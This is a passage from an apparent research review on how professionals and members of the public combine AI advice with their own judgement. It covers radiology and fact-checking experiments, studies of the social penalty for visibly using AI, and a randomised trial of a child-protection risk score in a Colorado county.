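Most of these participants were not professionals. But in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers also showed them an AI's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI did not use the clinical history.

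Radiologists vary a lot in skill, so each worked under several of these conditions. Most read different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. A further 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of disease and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Many chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by how closely these answers agreed with the averaged opinion of five specialist chest radiologists.

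The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18 percent of the way towards the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The AI helped when its predicted probability of disease was close to zero. It did harm when that probability was in the middle of the range, and when the radiologist was already confident that the patient was healthy.

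### Underweighting and double-counting

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how radiologists revise their estimates:

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(own odds)

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The evidence term measures how much more likely the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if they didn't. For someone who combined the information perfectly, *b* and *d* would both be 1, and the evidence term would count only what the AI adds to what they already know. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. In that model, they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

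Suppose that 20 percent of patients have a condition and a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 30 percent. The AI then estimates 2 percent, based on something she has missed. If she gave that evidence full weight, her estimate would fall to about 3 percent. With a weight of 0.26 (and, for simplicity, full weight on her own view), it would fall only to 18 percent.

Suppose instead that the AI gives 40 percent because of the same faint shadow she has already considered. Its estimate adds no information, so she should stay at 30. But 40 percent is twice the usual rate, and if she treats it as independent evidence, she will move up to 36. If she also gave it full weight, she would move to 53. Underweighting the AI partly protects her from double-counting, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more would help in the first case and hurt in the second.

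Underweighting alone could not explain the harm, because a person who adjusts an estimate in the right direction, but too little, still improves it. Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether radiologists readily raised their estimates but hesitated to lower them, perhaps for fear of being sued. But the radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI's prediction was close to zero, so that explanation doesn't fit either.

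*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports experimental evidence that people underweight AI advice when it comes as a recommendation instead of a probability. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, include double-counting in a theory of when AI assistance helps or harms. Moehring concludes in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly weaker AI can make a better partner if it relies on information that the person hasn't seen. Agency staff therefore need to know what goes into a score. A screener who has just read about a family's three earlier referrals should not treat a high score based on those referrals as a second opinion.

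People do not always underweight AI advice, however. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and co-authors in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions cut the rate of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. People can give AI too little weight on average and still make serious mistakes by following it. Experience helped, but not nearly enough to make the readers a reliable safeguard against AI errors.

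### Sorting cases instead of sharing them

If radiologists combine information badly, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction, a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time and a range of values for the harm of missing a disease. When a missed case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost everything. When the cost is high enough, radiologists should be involved in 51 percent of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The researchers conclude that radiologists should mainly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

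That conclusion depends on the errors persisting. Agarwal and colleagues say that training or experience might correct these errors. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help. The calculation also covers only one condition at a time. Copying this approach on a hotline would be riskier still, because a low score can accompany an alarming call whose content isn't in the model's data.

 

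Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested such a division. Members of the public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with or without seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people would have been more accurate if they had followed it. Between those values they were more accurate than the AI, and when the estimate was 50 percent they were right 62 percent of the time. The researchers used these results to design several arrangements for people and the AI to decide together, then tested them on new participants.

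| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides the clear cases, people the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides the clear cases, people the rest with AI | 74.9% |

Sorting the cases produced a small synergy. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they kept made almost no difference. It helped when people had to decide every case, as they do in most public agencies, and a signal with only three levels worked about as well as the exact probability.

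These participants made a different mistake from the radiologists. They gave the AI roughly the right weight but trusted their own research too much. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their use of the AI. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. Two experiments on different tasks cannot establish this, but an agency should find out which error its staff make before training them to correct it.

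### Learning from feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments may also have been unfair to people by giving them no chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition.

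Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its output, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can check them against results and so learn when the AI is reliable. Without feedback, an explanation may just make a wrong answer more persuasive.

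The evidence for this is thin. Only 24 effect sizes came from studies with both feedback and explanations, and none of the 74 studies compared people who got feedback with otherwise identical people who didn't. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that make this comparison. The fact-checking study also gives reason not to expect too much from feedback. Its participants saw the right answer after every statement, yet in the first stage, when they decided everything with the AI's help, they were right 73.5 percent of the time, about as often as the AI alone. However, they had no explanations and only 30 statements to learn from.

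Feedback in child protection is much worse than in any of these experiments. A screener may wait two years to learn whether a court removed a child, or never find out, and removal doesn't reliably show whether the report needed investigating. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning. An agency that wants its staff to learn when to override a tool would have to produce better feedback itself, for instance by having experienced colleagues review a sample of recent decisions.

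### What the laboratory leaves out

Many experiments recruit crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. *AutoAnalysis* found that crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so the averages could understate how much trained staff would gain. Professional skill doesn't guarantee a benefit, though, as the radiologists showed.

Participants also often see the same information as the AI, which rules out broken-leg cases, where the person knows a decisive fact that the AI lacks. Caseworkers normally have information the AI doesn't, as the radiologists did when they saw the clinical history. The result of a randomised trial in Colorado conflicted with the laboratory averages.

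Accuracy is usually the only goal in these experiments, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but terrible errors. Public agencies also have obligations that accuracy scores don't reflect, such as giving a family reasons for a decision and hearing its side.

The experiments' main limitation for studying whether respect for expertise matters is that they leave out the workplace. Participants in an online experiment have no manager counting how often they override the algorithm, and no colleagues who remember what happened to the last person who did. The experiments can show how people combine information when nobody is watching, but not how an agency's treatment of its staff affects their use of an algorithm's score.

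### Why a division of roles needs a date

Any division based on who is better at what depends on which people and which model were compared, and when. The researchers ran the first part of the radiology experiment between January and May 2022, according to its registration, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023). The AI they used dates from 2019. Radiologists may still make the same errors, but the finding that this AI beat 78 percent of them is not evidence of how a newer one would perform.

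The fact-checking study shows how quickly such a result can become outdated. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o, a leading model when they ran the experiment in 2024, with GPT-5.6 Sol. They assumed that people would respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model produced it, and did not test new participants.

| | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search (2026) |
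|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with AI | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases best left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Having people make every decision with AI help was slightly better than using the AI alone with the older model, but would be 3.4 percentage points worse with the newer one. The benefit of dividing the cases well, compared with full automation, falls from 2.3 points to 0.4 (the table's rounded figures differ slightly). Even these results may overstate how much people contribute, because when the researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent mistakes, 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

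Fact-checking suits a language model with web access unusually well, and a county's risk score does not improve every few months. But agencies rebuild their scores, as Allegheny did in 2018, and a score that nobody updates can get worse as benefit rules or reporting habits change. Staff change too, as Dekker and Woods warned. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) cites a field experiment in which using an AI tutor hurt students' learning, though a version with guidance from teachers largely avoided the problem.

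An agency that assigns some cases to staff and others to a tool should therefore record when it measured their strengths, which version of the tool it tested, and which workers took part. It should repeat the measurement whenever the tool changes, and at regular intervals otherwise. Each measurement requires a record of workers' judgements from before they see the tool's score, and a standard to compare those judgements with. If the agency waits two years for placement outcomes, it may have already replaced the tool it is testing. A panel of experienced caseworkers reading complete files, like the five specialists in the radiology experiment, could give an answer within weeks. This would measure agreement with experts rather than what was best for the child, so the agency would still need to check the panel's judgements against outcomes as they came in.

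## Experiments on status and perceived expertise

When a call screener changes her recommendation after seeing a risk score, her supervisor may conclude that she has an open mind, or that she couldn't judge the call on her own. Most laboratory experiments leave out such judgments about the worker.

Three beliefs about expertise can affect what a public worker does: her opinion of her own judgement, other people's opinion of her, and her opinion of the algorithm. An agency that tries to show respect for its workers' expertise could change any of these beliefs, and the effect on workers' decisions would depend on which ones changed.

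Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, gives a simple rule that helps to keep the three apart. Suppose a worker has chosen an answer and the tool then recommends a different one. She switches if

*p* ≤ κ − λ.

Here *p* is her confidence in her own answer, κ is the chance that the tool is right, and λ is the penalty she expects if others see her switch, measured in accuracy. If she expects no penalty, she follows whichever answer is more likely to be right, so she gives up an answer she is 70 percent sure of when the tool is right 85 percent of the time. If she expects a penalty of 20 points with the same tool, she switches only when she is at most 65 percent sure, so she keeps that answer and is wrong more often than necessary.

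In the model, workers know *p* and κ, but in an agency they have to estimate both. A worker who overrates herself or underrates the tool will also keep too many of her own answers, which lowers accuracy. There can be a penalty for overriding the tool, too. Where managers count overrides, as they did in Allegheny, staff may follow the tool even when they have better reason to trust themselves, and this also lowers accuracy.

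### When following the AI is visible

Almog tested the effect of the penalty in July 2025 by hiring 450 freelancers in the United States through the online marketplace Upwork, one of whom later withdrew their data. All had experience in data annotation or similar jobs. For $10, they sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. They gave an answer for each image, then saw a recommendation from an AI they knew was right 85 percent of the time. If the two answers differed, they could keep their own or switch.

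The freelancers also knew that a human-resources specialist would score them, and that the scores would help decide which 30 percent of them could return for a second session at double the pay. Almog randomly divided them into three groups. For the first group, the specialist would see only the percentage of final answers that were right. For the second, the specialist would also see how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. For the third, the specialist would see both measures, but Almog told these workers that the specialist had been assured of their strong record on Upwork.

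Participants knew that the specialist's only task was to judge how accurate they would be if they did the same job again with the same AI, so they had no obvious reason to hide that they had used it well. They still switched less when the specialist could see it. The table combines the two visible groups, whose results were almost identical.

| | Switching private | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
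| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Right before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Right at the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's own accuracy | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The drops in switching and final accuracy are too large to put down to chance, but the small difference in first answers could be due to chance.

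Visibility did not appear to bring benefits that made up for the loss. Workers in the visible groups spent about two seconds longer on each first answer but were no more accurate. Nor did they seem to get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. To check this, Almog randomly reversed 14 percent of the switches in the private group's results, which reduced that group's gain from the AI's help from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4. The visible groups had gained 20.3, about as much as if they had turned down a random selection of the advice they would otherwise have taken.

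The same behaviour would also reduce accuracy slightly with a weaker tool. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the worker accepted good advice 140 times and bad advice 30 times. If he randomly rejected 14 percent of the advice he had accepted, he would lose about 20 right answers and avoid about 4 wrong ones, and the pair's right decisions would fall from 810 to about 795.

The AI in Almog's experiment was much more accurate than the workers, though, at 85 percent of images against about 55 percent for their first answers. They disagreed on a little under half of the images, and on those the AI was right about 63 percentage points more often than the worker, so keeping one's own answer was usually a mistake. The workers also had no information that the AI lacked. A screener who has just spoken to the caller may have some, so an agency should not treat every fall in agreement with its tool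 as a loss.

### What the workers were afraid of

Almog attributes this to image concerns, meaning people's worry about what others will infer about their competence from their visible behaviour. To find out what workers thought following the AI would reveal about them, he let them choose whether one sentence in the public feedback on their Upwork profile would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement.

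Confidence was the choice of 11.9 percent of workers in the private group and 25.8 percent in the visible groups, where workers expected the feedback to show whether they had used the AI more than average. Effort remained the most popular choice, but it fell from 57.3 to 48.7 percent. The instructions may have prompted some of this, because they reminded workers in the visible groups that heavy reliance on AI could concern future employers. The shift towards confidence is still informative, because the instructions did not suggest which quality an employer would doubt. Later, 283 of the workers rated how important it was to signal each quality. They put effort first and confidence last for work in general, but confidence first for work with AI.

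The reassurance about workers' records made no detectable difference. Switching was 4.0 points lower than in the private group among workers who did not receive the reassurance, and 4.6 points lower among those who did. Some workers said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations of them, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but Almog had expected the reassurance to close at least part of the gap with the private group.

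The workers also marked other workers down for using AI. When 93 returning workers from the visible groups scored the profiles of 20 others, each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about one point, and each extra point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. Three additional switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Part of the evaluators' pay depended on how accurate one of the people they scored would be in the second session, and they were more likely to be matched with someone they had rated highly.

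A penalty of 0.36 is severe under Almog's rule. If a tool is right 85 percent of the time, a worker who expects that penalty would keep any answer she is more than 49 percent sure of.

The penalty may have been partly reasonable. If two people finish with the same accuracy and one switched less often, that person probably had more right answers to begin with, which could be a sign of skill. But a worker who reacts to the penalty by switching less becomes less accurate without becoming more skilled.

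Almog thinks the experiment understates image concerns because most employers are vaguer about what they reward. The instructions probably did have that effect, but other features of the experiment could have exaggerated these concerns. The participants were freelancers competing for a job from a stranger who knew almost nothing else about them, whereas a hotline supervisor may have worked with a screener for years. Many public employees also have more job security than freelancers.

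### Penalties in other occupations

Other experiments show that the workers' fear is realistic, at least for generative AI. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to think less of their competence and motivation if they used AI at work, and evaluators did think less of people who used it. According to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a Fuqua School of Business podcast with the three researchers, people judged AI users more harshly than those who got help from a colleague or other software. So the penalty is not just for needing help.

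The penalty for using AI also affected hiring, but its effect varied between evaluators. According to an earlier poster on the research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), evaluators who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate in a task where the evaluators' choices affected their own pay. The penalty may therefore shrink as AI use spreads. But Almog's evaluators had all just used AI for the same job, and most still penalised it.

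Evaluators sometimes marked people down for using AI even when the work was identical. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 percent lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Almog found no clear difference between men and women in how much they cut back on AI when their use was visible. The two results are compatible because Almog studied how people behave when they expect to be judged, not how evaluators judge them.

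*Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way a professional uses AI affects how peers rate their skill. At Johns Hopkins Medicine, an American hospital system, 276 clinicians each read one of three versions of a story about a physician treating a patient with diabetes. They rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 when the story did not mention generative AI, 4.99 when the physician used it to check a decision, and 3.79 when it was the main tool for the decision. Using AI only as a check therefore lowered the rating a little less than half as much as using it as the main tool.

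The same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments, yet they rated physicians lower for using it. Yang and colleagues used a convenience sample from one health system, and a clinician reading a short story knows much less about the physician than a real colleague would. The result still suggests another advantage of making a preliminary decision before seeing the score, as Douglas County's teams do. That order discourages copying, and it may also help workers use the advice without appearing to depend on it. However, Almog's workers also answered first and still worried about being seen changing their answers.

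*How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (2026) reports that people stigmatised coworkers who seemed dependent on AI and were less willing to help them. On a busy hotline, where screeners ask each other about difficult calls, losing that help could matter more than colleagues’ low opinion.

Members of the public react similarly. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people judged made-up advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with those who used AI. Unlike in the study of engineers, the doctors' demographics made little difference. *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens’ Expectations* found that citizens in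 Norway tended to care less about officials' technical expertise when those officials used AI. An official may therefore see a decision-support tool as a threat to her professional standing even if her managers welcome it.

Most of these experiments concern people who chose to use a chatbot or a similar assistant. A risk score is different because the agency shows it to everyone, so others can't infer anything about a worker who looks at it. Almog's experiment is closer to that situation, since all workers saw a recommendation and only their response to it could count against them.

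### Experience, seniority and being outperformed

Experience might make workers better at using a tool, but it might also give them a reputation they are reluctant to risk. In *Friend or Foe?*, Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2023) separated task experience from seniority in a field study of medical chart coding, the work of turning patients' records into standard codes. They built an AI system for a publicly traded company and compared how much it helped different employees. People who had done more of the task gained more from the AI, but senior employees gained less than junior ones.

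Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to lower trust in the AI, which they think came from senior employees' broader responsibilities rather than seniority itself. People responsible for more than speed on one task may be right to treat a new system cautiously. However, researchers cannot randomly assign seniority, so other differences between senior and junior staff could explain the result. For a public agency, the finding suggests that the people who know the task best and those with the highest rank may respond to the same tool in opposite ways.

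Almog, however, found that freelancers with long records on Upwork reduced their use of the AI about as much as newer ones when the specialist could see that use. Those records gave them no rank over their colleagues, though, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a senior caseworker would behave.

The tool's reputation also matters, and better performance does not always improve it. HIIG's *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), a blog post from a research institute in Berlin, describes an experiment in which 797 people imagined having just finished a poker tournament, either level with or behind a human or AI opponent. They then said how willing they would be to work with that opponent on an unrelated task.

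Participants were generally more willing to work with an AI than with a person. But when the AI had beaten them, they trusted it much less and even rated it less competent. The post attributes this to participants defending their self-esteem. It recommends that companies stop emphasising the superiority of their AI systems and present them as partners.

The advice is partly sensible, since an agency that launches a risk score by announcing that the score outperforms its caseworkers should expect some of them to resist. But workers can't decide well when to override a tool unless they know how often it is right. An agency could show staff where the tool does better, where they do better, and what the tool leaves out. This would give them accurate information without turning every disagreement into a contest. The poker experiment didn't test this approach, and imagining a loss at cards is very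 different from losing authority over decisions one has made for years.

### Officials and advice they already agree with

Public officials might defer too much to a tool because it seems objective, which is known as automation bias. They might also use it selectively, accepting advice that fits what they already believe. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared these possibilities in an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers.

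The officers each read up to three short scenarios, about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and completed 294 in total. In each scenario, they chose one of two locations to go to in order to cut off the suspects' escape, and a mock AI system recommended one of the two. The researchers had asked other officers beforehand which location an experienced officer would expect to be right. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers would expect the suspects to escape by motorway in a fast car. For each scenario, the researchers randomized whether the AI recommended the expected location or the other one, and whether it gave a short explanation.

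The officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

| AI's recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Conflicts with professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted matching advice an estimated 0.38 points more. The explanations had no statistically significant effect. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 percent higher odds of following the advice, so a difference of 0.38 points would on its own change behaviour only slightly.

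Selten and colleagues conclude that officers show confirmation bias, but their data support a weaker conclusion. Even when the advice conflicted with professional judgement, average trust was well above the middle of the scale, so officers did not reject it outright. The scenarios also had no right answer. If suspects nearly always flee by motorway, an AI that sends officers elsewhere is probably less reliable, and a careful officer should trust it less. To distinguish bias from good judgement, researchers would need cases in which the officers' expectation was sometimes wrong and the AI had a known record of accuracy.

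Selective use is harder to defend when it rests on a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, whose work Selten and colleagues discuss, ran three experiments on this in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias.

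The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It was about equally strong whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. Even a fair tool could therefore lead to unfair decisions if people accept its warnings about one group more readily than those about another.

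When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence. They ran it shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This comes closer than the other experiments to showing the effect of a change in shared expectations, but they had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal, so it is only one possible explanation.

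### Whether secure status would help

An agency that values its workers' expertise might make them feel secure enough to change their minds. If they stopped expecting a penalty for following the tool, λ in Almog's rule would fall to zero, and they would switch whenever the tool was more likely to be right. The difference between Almog's private and visible groups supports this idea, as do the penalties that Reif, Acar, Yang and their colleagues measured. The poker experiment also fits, if people who feel less threatened judge a tool's competence more fairly.

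The same treatment could also protect overconfidence, because praise can raise *p* without making a worker right more often. Selten's findings on police officers suggest this, because the officers already preferred advice that agreed with them, and praise would give them little reason to examine advice that didn't more closely. The findings on fact-checkers who trusted their own research too much also suggest it, as do those on senior chart coders, if the coders' caution came partly from their standing. But none of these studies measured whether people felt secure, and the officers and chart coders may have had good reasons for their caution.

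Almog's reassurance comes closest to a direct test. Workers who knew that the specialist thought well of them should have switched more if security made them more open to advice, and less if it made them overconfident. There was no measurable difference in either direction. However, the reassurance was a weak form of respect, since it was a single sentence in the instructions and covered only the workers' past record. Workers were not told that the specialist would think no less of them for following the AI.

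That distinction could matter for what managers in an agency tell their staff. Telling staff that managers trust their judgement may raise the standard they feel they have to meet on their own, as it did for some of Almog's workers. Telling them that good caseworkers often change their minds would address the fear of seeming unsure more directly. Managers could support this message by praising both switches and overrides when they are well founded. These last two suggestions are inferred from what the workers feared, and none of these experiments tried them.

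None of them varied an agency's culture either. Almog changed what one evaluator could see during a half-hour job, most of the penalty studies changed the description of a stranger, and Selten and colleagues changed the advice. A proper test would randomly assign whole offices to different ways of treating staff who follow or override a tool, and then compare the quality of their decisions. Selten and colleagues cite fieldwork in which police in the Netherlands and Germany used similar prediction systems differently because of their administrative cultures, but police forces in two countries differ in many other ways.

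For now, the clearest practical lesson is that measuring synergy carries a risk. An agency needs to record workers' judgements before they see the score, and this record also shows exactly who changed their minds, which is the information that made Almog's workers less accurate. The agency could reduce the risk by giving the records to an analysis team that reports only group results to the managers who decide on promotions. That would not be enough in Douglas County, where a supervisor sits in on the workers' team meeting and can see whether the score changes the decision.

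## Randomised trials in public agencies

An agency can test a risk score by choosing at random which families' scores to show staff. Both groups of families have the same staff, managers and rules, so if children in one group later do better by more than chance would explain, the score is the likely cause. Researchers have run such trials in at least three child-protection agencies and one criminal court, all in the United States.

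### The Colorado trial

The most detailed trial took place in a large, unnamed Colorado county (not Douglas). Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children whose families appeared in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022.

Three or four teams met each weekday morning to review the reports received since their last meeting. Each team had about five members, including at least one supervisor, drawn from a pool of about 170 workers. One member usually searched the county's records while another took notes. After someone read the full account of the call aloud, one member, typically the supervisor, entered the report's number into the tool. For families in the intervention group, the tool showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the household's highest score most prominent. It showed no score for families in the control group. The team then discussed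 the report until everyone agreed on what to do. Teams sent an investigator in about 30 percent of cases.

The team had full authority over that decision. The tool made no recommendation. Managers encouraged staff to consult it but did not require them to, and staff faced no professional penalty for ignoring it. When a score was available, note-takers recorded it in at least 73 percent of decisions. Use was probably higher, since a note-taker could forget to record the score.

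Before the trial, staff practised on examples in which the score would mislead anyone who relied on it alone. A child with no history gets a low score even if the caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse and state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history gets a high score even if the caller describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

Grimon and Mills randomly assigned whole households, identified through the mother, and each child kept the same status if someone reported the family again. A family in the control group therefore had no score throughout the trial. This matters because hotlines receive repeat reports about many families.

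### What happened to the children

Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records, because the agency's own records partly reflect its decisions. They counted six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the assignment because an investigation can itself send a child to a doctor.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
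|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency-room visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. Researchers conventionally want it below 0.05, and none of the six outcomes meets that threshold. But all six differences are in the same direction, and when Grimon and Mills averaged the outcomes into a single harm index, the index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. They had registered the six outcomes in advance but not a way of combining them. Most other ways of combining them gave similar results, but counting the visits that fell into any of the six categories gave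 a weaker result, a 13 percent fall with a p-value of 0.10.

The headline result is a fall of about 21 percent in injury admissions, from about 17 per 100 children to about 13. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of more than 40 percent to a rise of about 2 percent, so the estimate is too uncertain to plan a budget around. Drafts from 2025 put the fall at 29 percent. Since an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills have removed 544 children whose reports went to an overflow meeting where staff did not open the tool. This probably does not explain the smaller estimate. They mention the removal to explain a change in a different result, and leaving out children whom the score could not have affected would normally make its estimated effect larger.

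The improvement was concentrated among the children who came to the most harm. Without the score, 1.5 percent of children ended up in the worst 1 percent of the whole sample on the harm index, compared with about 0.6 percent with it, or about 20 fewer children. The p-value is 0.004, but this comparison was not in the registered plan. Grimon and Mills argue that preventing these 20 cases more than paid for the tool. They estimate that maltreatment costs the public $62,500 or more per child, while building the tool and running it for two years cost about $280,000.

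Two alternative explanations look unlikely. The county did not investigate more families overall, so the gain did not come from more investigations. Families in the intervention group also did not clearly use hospitals less in general, as they might have if they had become afraid to take an injured child to one.

The results on race are much less certain. Teams without the score were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores, and this gap almost disappeared when teams had the score. But the sample included only about 170 Black children, and one comparison group may have had as few as 23. The gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others also narrowed by an estimated 50 to 80 percent, though the change could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result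 for these gaps, which its authors have since traced to an error in how a statistical command handled their variables.

### How the score may have helped

The risk score did not lead teams to investigate more of the highest-scoring families, which is the obvious way for it to help. At each score level, they investigated roughly the same share of families with the tool as without it. A high score can be accurate and still be a poor reason for another visit. Investigators had already visited 30 percent of the children with the very highest scores in the year before the report, and the call itself often gave teams enough information to decide whether to investigate.

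The score changed which families the teams chose to investigate. Random assignment had made the two groups of children equally at risk, and children whose reports the teams closed got no investigation. Better outcomes among one group's closed cases would therefore mean that its teams were better at identifying families they could safely leave alone. When teams had the score, the harm index of children in closed cases was 0.06 standard deviations lower, although the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10. Investigated families showed the opposite pattern. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries on 11 percent of the children in the intervention group, compared with 6 percent in the control group.

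Grimon and Mills think the score drew staff's attention to information it did not contain. Staff knew that it summarised the family's history but did not use the current allegation. Suppose a team hears a call about a child left alone overnight and then sees a score of 17. The team may ask what is different now, such as who has custody, or whether this is the same complaint as last year. They also spend less time searching the family's records themselves.

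The teams' notes offer only loose support for this explanation. When a score was available, the notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Only the second difference has a p-value below 0.05. The researchers chose these groups of words because they matched how the tool was designed. A model trained to guess from the topics in the notes whether a team had access to the score did only slightly better than chance.

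Nearly all the reduction in harm occurred in complicated cases, meaning those where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been to hospital for a reason linked to maltreatment. The tool's score made almost no difference in straightforward cases. This suggests that the tool did more than remind everyone to take the job seriously, because a reminder should have spread the benefit more evenly.

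It is unclear whether the specific score mattered. Teams opened the tool for control families too, so opening it cannot explain the results. For 11 percent of the children in the intervention group, staff tried to see the score but it was temporarily unavailable, and those children did about as well as the control group. This suggests that staff had to see a score for the tool to help. But a score of 14 might have prompted the same useful conversation as an 18, and Grimon and Mills accept that any visible score might have helped by making staff think about the family's past. Researchers could test this by showing some teams a vaguer signal, or a summary of the family's history without a score.

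### Whether the tool would have done as well alone

Synergy requires staff using the score to do better than both staff without it and the tool alone. The experiment found the first, but the claim about the second comes from a calculation, because the tool never decided a child's case by itself. State law requires staff to investigate some allegations whatever the score, and forbids them from investigating others.

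The calculation assumes that the tool would have sent investigators to the highest-scoring 30 percent of children in the control group, the same share that staff chose. Because staff investigated about 30 percent of families at every score level, staff and the tool would both have chosen only about 9 of every 100 children, and each would have chosen another 21 that the other did not.

When staff and the tool agree on whether to investigate a child, the researchers use the actual outcome. For the 21 children whom only the staff investigated, they assume that cancelling the investigation would have done no harm. For the 21 whom only the tool would have investigated, they reduce each child's harm-related hospital visits by an assumed benefit, but not below zero. They repeat the calculation for a range of assumed benefits.

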